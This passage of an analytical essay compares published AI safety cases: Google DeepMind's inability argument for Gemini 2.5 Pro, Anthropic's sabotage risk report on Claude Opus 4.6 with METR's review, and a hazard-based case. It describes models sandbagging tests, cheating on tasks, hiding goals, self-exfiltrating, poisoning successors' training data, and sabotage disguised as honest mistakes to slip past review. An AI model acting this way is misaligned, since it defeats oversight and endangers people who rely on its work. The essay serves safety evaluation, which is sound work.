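  - Second premise: the model lacks that level of stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness. Support: tests of both abilities on stand-in tasks.

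Stealth is the ability to act without the people in charge noticing. Situational awareness is the information a model has about itself and its surroundings, such as whether someone is testing it.

If both premises are true, every route needs two abilities and the model doesn't have both, so the conclusion follows without a list of routes. The argument works like the 200-litre supply in the tank example, but its author has to show that every route needs both abilities, because a single exception would make the first premise false.

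The "or" makes the second premise easier to support, because the model only has to lack one of the abilities. But even excellent test results can't make up for doubt about the first premise.

The evidence for the first premise is thin. Phuong and colleagues cite two papers for the view that severe harm requires situational awareness. The reviewers think these papers show at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. For the view that severe harm also requires stealth, Phuong and colleagues rely on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They label the support "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph with the claim that oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company.

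A company's experience with its employees doesn't show what a misaligned model could do. Sabotage may be rare because oversight works or because few employees want to harm their employer, and only the first reason would apply to a model that wanted to cause harm. The reviewers add that AI systems act faster than people, can produce more than anyone can check, and may all make the same mistake at once.

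The evidence for the second premise is better but still limited. The reviewers judged the tests to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on these tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacks the abilities in real use. They modelled the deployed system as eleven components, including memory, tools, monitoring software and human overseers. The tests covered only one component, the language model itself. In use, the instructions and stored information given to a model can include much about its situation that was missing from the test.

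A model might also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. To do this, it would usually have to know that someone is testing it, which takes situational awareness. A low score for situational awareness could therefore mean that the model has very little of it or that it has enough to sandbag. The reviewers point out that the case doesn't rule out sandbagging.

### What the reviewers did in four person-months

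The six members of the review team each spent about one day a week on the project for three months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the top-level claim before they started and could comment on a draft. Each member first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. Together, these notes already contained many of the problems that the team later analysed in detail.

The reviewers found missing side-claims, undefined terms and unresolved defeaters. They used Assurance 2.0, so some of these faults depart only from a stricter standard than Google DeepMind had set itself. The missing side-claims would matter under any standard. A side-claim for the first premise might read, "Every way for this model to cause severe harm in this deployment requires both abilities, whatever tools it has and whoever else is involved."

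Anyone trying to support that sentence would have to settle questions the case leaves open. The case doesn't define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. It describes the deployment as "internal". This could mean only the research staff of Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and software on billions of devices. It is also unclear whether the case covers a person and a scheming model acting together. Barrett and Bloomfield had the same difficulty with such mixed scenarios when they worked on the safety case for RobotCorp's coding agent.

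Phuong and colleagues did describe three threat models: sabotage of code, of research and of decisions. The reviewers call these a useful start, but found no argument that the three were complete. They therefore brainstormed routes of their own and developed four:

- A misaligned model weakens the company's safety systems, and a later model takes advantage of this.
- Staff rely on AI so heavily that they no longer understand their own systems and can't tell when something has gone wrong.
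- A misaligned model causes severe harm directly.
- Human error creates unsafe conditions in which a model causes severe harm.

The second route requires no stealth or situational awareness, and it could happen even if the model has exactly the goals its developers intended. Capability tests can't rule it out, because it depends on how people change their behaviour around the model.

The reviewers don't argue that their own list is complete. They don't need to, because a single exception would disprove the claim that every route needs two abilities. Outside review is therefore worthwhile even when the reviewers have little time and no access to confidential information.

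Their criticism would be less serious if the case was only a research exercise. The published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had relied on it when deciding to deploy the model, and they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. They also praise it as more explicit than most public justifications for deploying a frontier model, and a vaguer document would have been harder to criticize so precisely.

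Even if the premises were true in 2025, they would not stay true for long. Phuong and colleagues expected the case to hold for immediate successors of the model within four months. But situational awareness makes a model more useful, so ordinary product development tends to increase it and undermine the second premise. The reviewers recommend stating in advance what behaviour would show that the case no longer holds.

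### Whether accidents refute a claim about scheming

The reviewers give two counterexamples to the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimate that this cost the UK economy up to £2.3 billion. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

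Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the $1 billion threshold the reviewers set for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike outage probably exceeded it. If it did, that one case is enough to show that severe harm doesn't require stealth, because nobody at CrowdStrike was hiding anything.

These accidents count fully against the top-level claim in Phuong and colleagues' diagram, which is not limited to scheming. Phuong and colleagues could reply that their case is only about scheming, since the text of their paper often refers to severe harm "via scheming". But the reviewers understand that they made the top-level claim broad on purpose, because they expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not a model was scheming.

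Accidents are weaker evidence against a narrower claim about deliberate harm. Suppose a company's engineers make a million software changes a year, one change in 10,000 contains a dangerous mistake, and reviewers miss 1% of those mistakes. On average, one dangerous mistake gets through each year. A saboteur who made a single dangerous change would face the same reviewers and have only a 1% chance of success. The yearly accident shows that the oversight has a gap, but not that someone looking for it would probably find it.

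Sabotage can still be more likely to succeed than this suggests. A saboteur can choose a place where review is weak. If each failed attempt looks like an honest mistake, the saboteur may also get to try again, and ten attempts at 1% each would give almost a 10% chance of success. Making a change look like a mistake takes some stealth, but perhaps much less than a top human has. The accidents therefore weaken, but don't refute, the claim that deliberate harm requires exceptional stealth.

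How much they weaken it depends on the deployment. CrowdStrike's mistake did so much damage because its software had privileged access to millions of computers. A model that helps write updates for Google's Android phones might have a similar reach, while one that only summarizes research papers would not.

It would fix part of the problem to claim only that the model won't cause severe harm by scheming, and to leave mistakes to a separate safety case, as the RobotCorp team did. Dropping the premise about stealth and arguing only that the model lacks sufficient situational awareness would make the argument simpler but weaker, since it would then depend on one set of tests.

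### Eight pathways for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic took the more familiar approach of describing routes to harm one at a time. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 concludes that the risk of a catastrophe through the model's misaligned actions is "very low but not negligible". The report defines sabotage as a model with powerful access inside an organization tampering with that organization's systems or decisions, which makes a later catastrophe more likely. It leaves out threats in which people's harmful intentions play a central role.

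Four general claims support the conclusion:

1. A model trained by Anthropic's current methods is unlikely to have dangerous goals that it pursues consistently across many situations.
2. Anthropic's tests and monitoring found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
4. The model's ability to reason without leaving visible traces and to carry out long, complex plans is limited, so it would struggle to do ambitious harm without getting caught.

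Anthropic then considers eight pathways and rates how much protection different factors give against each. The table shows its ratings for two of these factors. The last column shows how METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do, later judged the reasoning about each pathway:

| Pathway | Lack of dangerous goals | Monitoring and related safeguards | METR on the reasoning |
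|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Doing safety research badly on purpose, in many small ways | Strong | Weak | Significant issues |
| 2. Sabotaging a few important pieces of safety research | Moderate | Moderate | Sufficient |
| 3. Leaving weaknesses in code for later models to use | Moderate | Moderate | Sufficient |
| 4. Corrupting the training data of later models | Strong | Moderate | Significant issues |
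| 5. Copying itself out of the company and operating independently | Moderate | Moderate | Sufficient |
| 6. Running unmonitored inside the company | Moderate | Weak | Sufficient |
| 7. Sabotaging research at other AI developers that use it | Moderate | Moderate | Sufficient |
| 8. Distorting decisions in major governments that use it | Strong | Weak | Significant issues |

Anthropic describes the eight as intermediate events that could make a catastrophe possible, and expects that most of the relevant risk would have to pass through these or similar events. Like ONR's list of damaged reactor states, such a list can be short, but it has to include every kind of event that matters.

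### How Anthropic justifies the list

Anthropic calls the eight pathways "sufficiently representative" and says that a strong case against each would give reasonably high assurance against catastrophic risk overall. In a short section called "Other pathways", it concedes that there are many other routes and that nobody understands the range of possibilities deeply. It claims only that the vast majority of the risk comes from the eight pathways and from others with similar risk factors that similar safeguards address, without arguing that the list is sufficient.

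This claim sorts all routes to catastrophe into three groups:

- routes on the list
- unlisted routes that the same safeguards would stop
- unlisted routes that they would not stop

Anthropic claims that the third group contains very little of the risk. The report offers no direct evidence for this, such as a second team's list or a record of how complete earlier lists turned out to be. The claim is also hard to test, because people have to think of a route before they can tell which group it belongs to.

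The best support comes from the four general claims, since they don't depend on the list. If Opus 4.6 has no dangerous goals, it will not deliberately follow any pathway, including those missing from the list of eight. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model has such goals and that, if it does, each pathway has an independent 1% chance of leading to catastrophe. The eight pathways together would carry a risk of about 0.08%. Fifty unlisted pathways of the same kind would raise the total to about 0.44%. Adding more pathways could not raise it above 1%, because all of them require the dangerous goals.

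Such a limit is valuable, but if the evidence about goals turns out to be wrong, protection weakens on every pathway at once, listed or not. The pathway-by-pathway analysis can't make up for this common cause of failure, because every row of the table relies on the same evidence.

The limit also doesn't apply to routes that don't require consistent dangerous goals. Anthropic admits that its case is weaker against a model that behaves dangerously only in unusual situations. Its description of the threat includes "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations", but none of the eight pathways is about an innocent mistake. A mistake can do enormous damage, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. Good intentions don't prevent mistakes, though code review and monitoring may catch them.

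Anthropic ends the report with a table of circumstances that would call its conclusions into doubt. This is good practice, and many entries are specific. For example, the company would reconsider if a new model scored above 60% on one test of covert sabotage, or if fewer than 25 technical staff could see what a model was doing in a setting where one of the pathways applies. But the table doesn't include the discovery of a serious pathway that the report didn't list. Since Anthropic says that nobody understands the range of pathways well, such a discovery seems at least as likely as some of the events the table does include.

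### METR's review of the sabotage report

METR read the unredacted report and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that the risk is very low but not negligible. It also agrees with the step from low risk on each of the eight pathways to low risk overall, and rates both the reasoning and the information for that step as "Sufficient".

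METR's top rating, "sufficient", also covers reasoning with minor flaws that are unlikely to affect the main conclusion. METR doesn't explain why it gave this step that rating, and its review doesn't include its own list of pathways to compare with Anthropic's. The rating shows that informed outsiders read the list and saw no serious gap. The experiment with the car fault tree suggests that this is weaker evidence of completeness than a separate search would have been.

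METR's main objections concern the evidence about goals. It thinks the model may recognize artificial tests and behave better in them. It also knew of misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's assessment had not caught, and concluded there might be more. METR found 19 runs in which the model cheated on its tasks, compared with five for the previous model, though it didn't check the two in exactly the same way. It is "uncertain" about Anthropic's third claim, that the model could not hide its goals.

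These doubts explain the last column of the table above. The three pathways with "significant issues" are the ones where Anthropic rates the lack of dangerous goals as strong protection. In two of them, monitoring provides only weak protection, so little protection remains if the evidence about goals is unreliable. The same doubt applies to unlisted pathways, but METR rates each listed pathway separately, so its ratings don't cover them.

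METR says it is more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. This record is good evidence against quick, obvious harm, but much weaker evidence against corrupted training data or misleading safety research, which might take months to have a visible effect.

An earlier METR review, of the version Anthropic shared on 11 February, identified a gap between pathways. Anthropic had argued that somebody would probably notice if misaligned behaviour spread among many copies of the model. METR accepted this for use inside the company but not outside it, where Anthropic has no monitoring designed to catch sabotage. Anthropic had limited its overall assessment to internal use, so METR thought the possibility of misaligned behaviour spreading outside the company, and perhaps from there into it, "seems assumed away". The gap resembles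 the missing handover between air traffic regions that Greenwell and colleagues described.

METR classed this as a minor issue and dropped it after Anthropic revised the report. The revision also removed two significant issues and five other minor ones. METR still wanted Anthropic to add to its table of circumstances the condition that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale in ways that could give the model more opportunity for sabotage than it has at Anthropic. Anthropic's summer 2025 report had included this condition. Without it, the argument about the seventh pathway could become much weaker and no one would have a reason to reopen the case.

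METR could ask questions, read confidential passages and get the report changed, but it worked from Anthropic's list. Google DeepMind's reviewers made their own list, but they saw only published material and had to guess at important details. A review team with METR's access could also make its own list before working from the company's. METR's independence was also limited because Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. METR discloses this and wants the company's control limited to redactions in future.

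### Whether the list covers an attack on another company

A good case to try on Anthropic's list is a Claude model that attacks an outside company during testing, much as agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

None of the eight pathways clearly covers a model attacking a company from outside. The fifth involves a model that copies itself to outside computers, but a model can attack a company without copying itself. The seventh is about AI developers that use Claude in their own research, whereas this attack would come from outside the victim. Anthropic's definition of sabotage also fits poorly, because it covers tampering with the organization that gave the model its access.

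The attack would therefore have to come under "Other pathways", and some similar safeguards would address it. For example, Anthropic monitors and limits traffic from its computers to the internet, which could reveal an attack in progress. But evidence that the model lacks dangerous goals would help less if the model took the attack to be part of its assigned task. Safeguards for everyday use by employees might also not cover a test environment.

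A single attack of this kind would show that a route to real harm can fall outside all eight pathways and not be covered by some of the protections they share. It would not refute Anthropic's conclusion, which is about catastrophes. But a developer that learned of such an attack, even at another company, would have good reason to add a pathway.

### The wider risk report and a gap in a two-way split

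Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a broader document for the same month, keeps the eight sabotage pathways and the section on other pathways, and places them in one of four categories of risk. The other three are automated research, the production of known chemical and biological weapons, and the production of new ones. Anthropic says the report covers "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". Human misuse of a model for cyberattacks, for example, has no category of its own. Anthropic chose the categories by priority, so low risk in all four doesn't establish low risk overall.

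The automated research category covers the danger that AI could speed up technical progress so much that it upsets the balance of power or helps AI systems with dangerous goals. Anthropic judged this risk very low and thought Opus 4.6 was far from able to fully automate research in important fields. METR reviewed this part of the report separately in May 2026 and objected that research could accelerate substantially before full automation.

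"Fully automated" and "not fully automated" together cover every possibility, so the list is complete by construction. The gap is in the second entry, which includes both slow and very fast research and needed its own argument. For example, if a model did 80% of the work on a project almost instantly, the researchers could finish in a fifth of the usual time while still doing the rest themselves.

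METR also criticized Anthropic for relying on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought was too small and too coarse to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

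### A case that starts from hazardous events

Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticized AI safety cases for starting from a finished model and sketched an alternative. Its top-level claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They divide this claim by hazardous event, as an engineer would for an aircraft or a chemical plant, and develop two examples: the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while hiding different ones.

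The argument under each event covers development, deployment and the time after deployment. For weapons, the developer would first recognize that the training data contains dangerous knowledge and that nobody can remove all of it. Training the model to refuse harmful requests reduces the remaining risk, and further safeguards reduce it again. Finally, a named person decides whether to accept the risk that remains, including side effects such as a model that flatters its users more.

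This approach corrects a weakness in the other two cases, which contain much less about decisions made before the model existed. Google DeepMind's reviewers likewise argue that testing a finished product is not enough without evidence about the developer's processes and organization. A developer that removed dangerous material from the training data could also cite the removal as evidence against unlisted routes to harm, since a model can't easily reproduce material it never learned.

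The list of stages leaves no gaps in time, but the list of hazardous events is incomplete. Feakins and colleagues describe their two events as "two of many" and say it is currently unclear which events a safety case for frontier AI should include. This is reasonable in a teaching example, but a developer using the same diagram for a real model would need to add the missing events and a side-claim that no others matter. The paper doesn't provide a method for either.

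The two events also differ in kind, since one is something a model can do and the other is a hidden feature of its goals. A deceptive model that helped someone build a weapon would belong under both. This overlap is harmless if each event gets a full analysis, but it suggests that the list did not come from a single way of dividing up the possibilities. Without one, it is hard to tell what a third or fourth entry should be.

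Trying the same four routes on all three cases shows where they leave gaps:

| Route | Google DeepMind's case | Anthropic's sabotage report | The case by hazardous event |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's honest mistake disables millions of computers | Within the top-level claim, but the two abilities have no bearing on it | Part of the threat description, but not a pathway | Not one of the two events |
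| Staff no longer understand the systems that AI maintains | Within the top-level claim, but the two abilities have no bearing on it | Not a pathway, though partly covered by the circumstances that would reopen the case | Not one of the two events |
| Someone uses the model to help build a weapon | Unclear whether it is in scope | Left to other parts of the wider risk report | Covered |
| A model under test attacks another company | Depends on whether a test counts as deployment | No clear match | Covered only if the model was deceiving its developers |

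None of the three cases has a developed argument for the first route, even though a similar accident has already happened without AI. The cases deal mainly with models with bad goals or people with bad intentions, which may be why none includes a subclaim about ordinary error.

Feakins and colleagues recommend that AI developers keep hazard logs, which record each hazard and who is responsible for dealing with it. If developers published at least the headings of their logs, each could check its own list against the others, and reviewers could ask why a hazard in one log was absent from another. Comparing logs would not reveal a hazard that every developer had missed.
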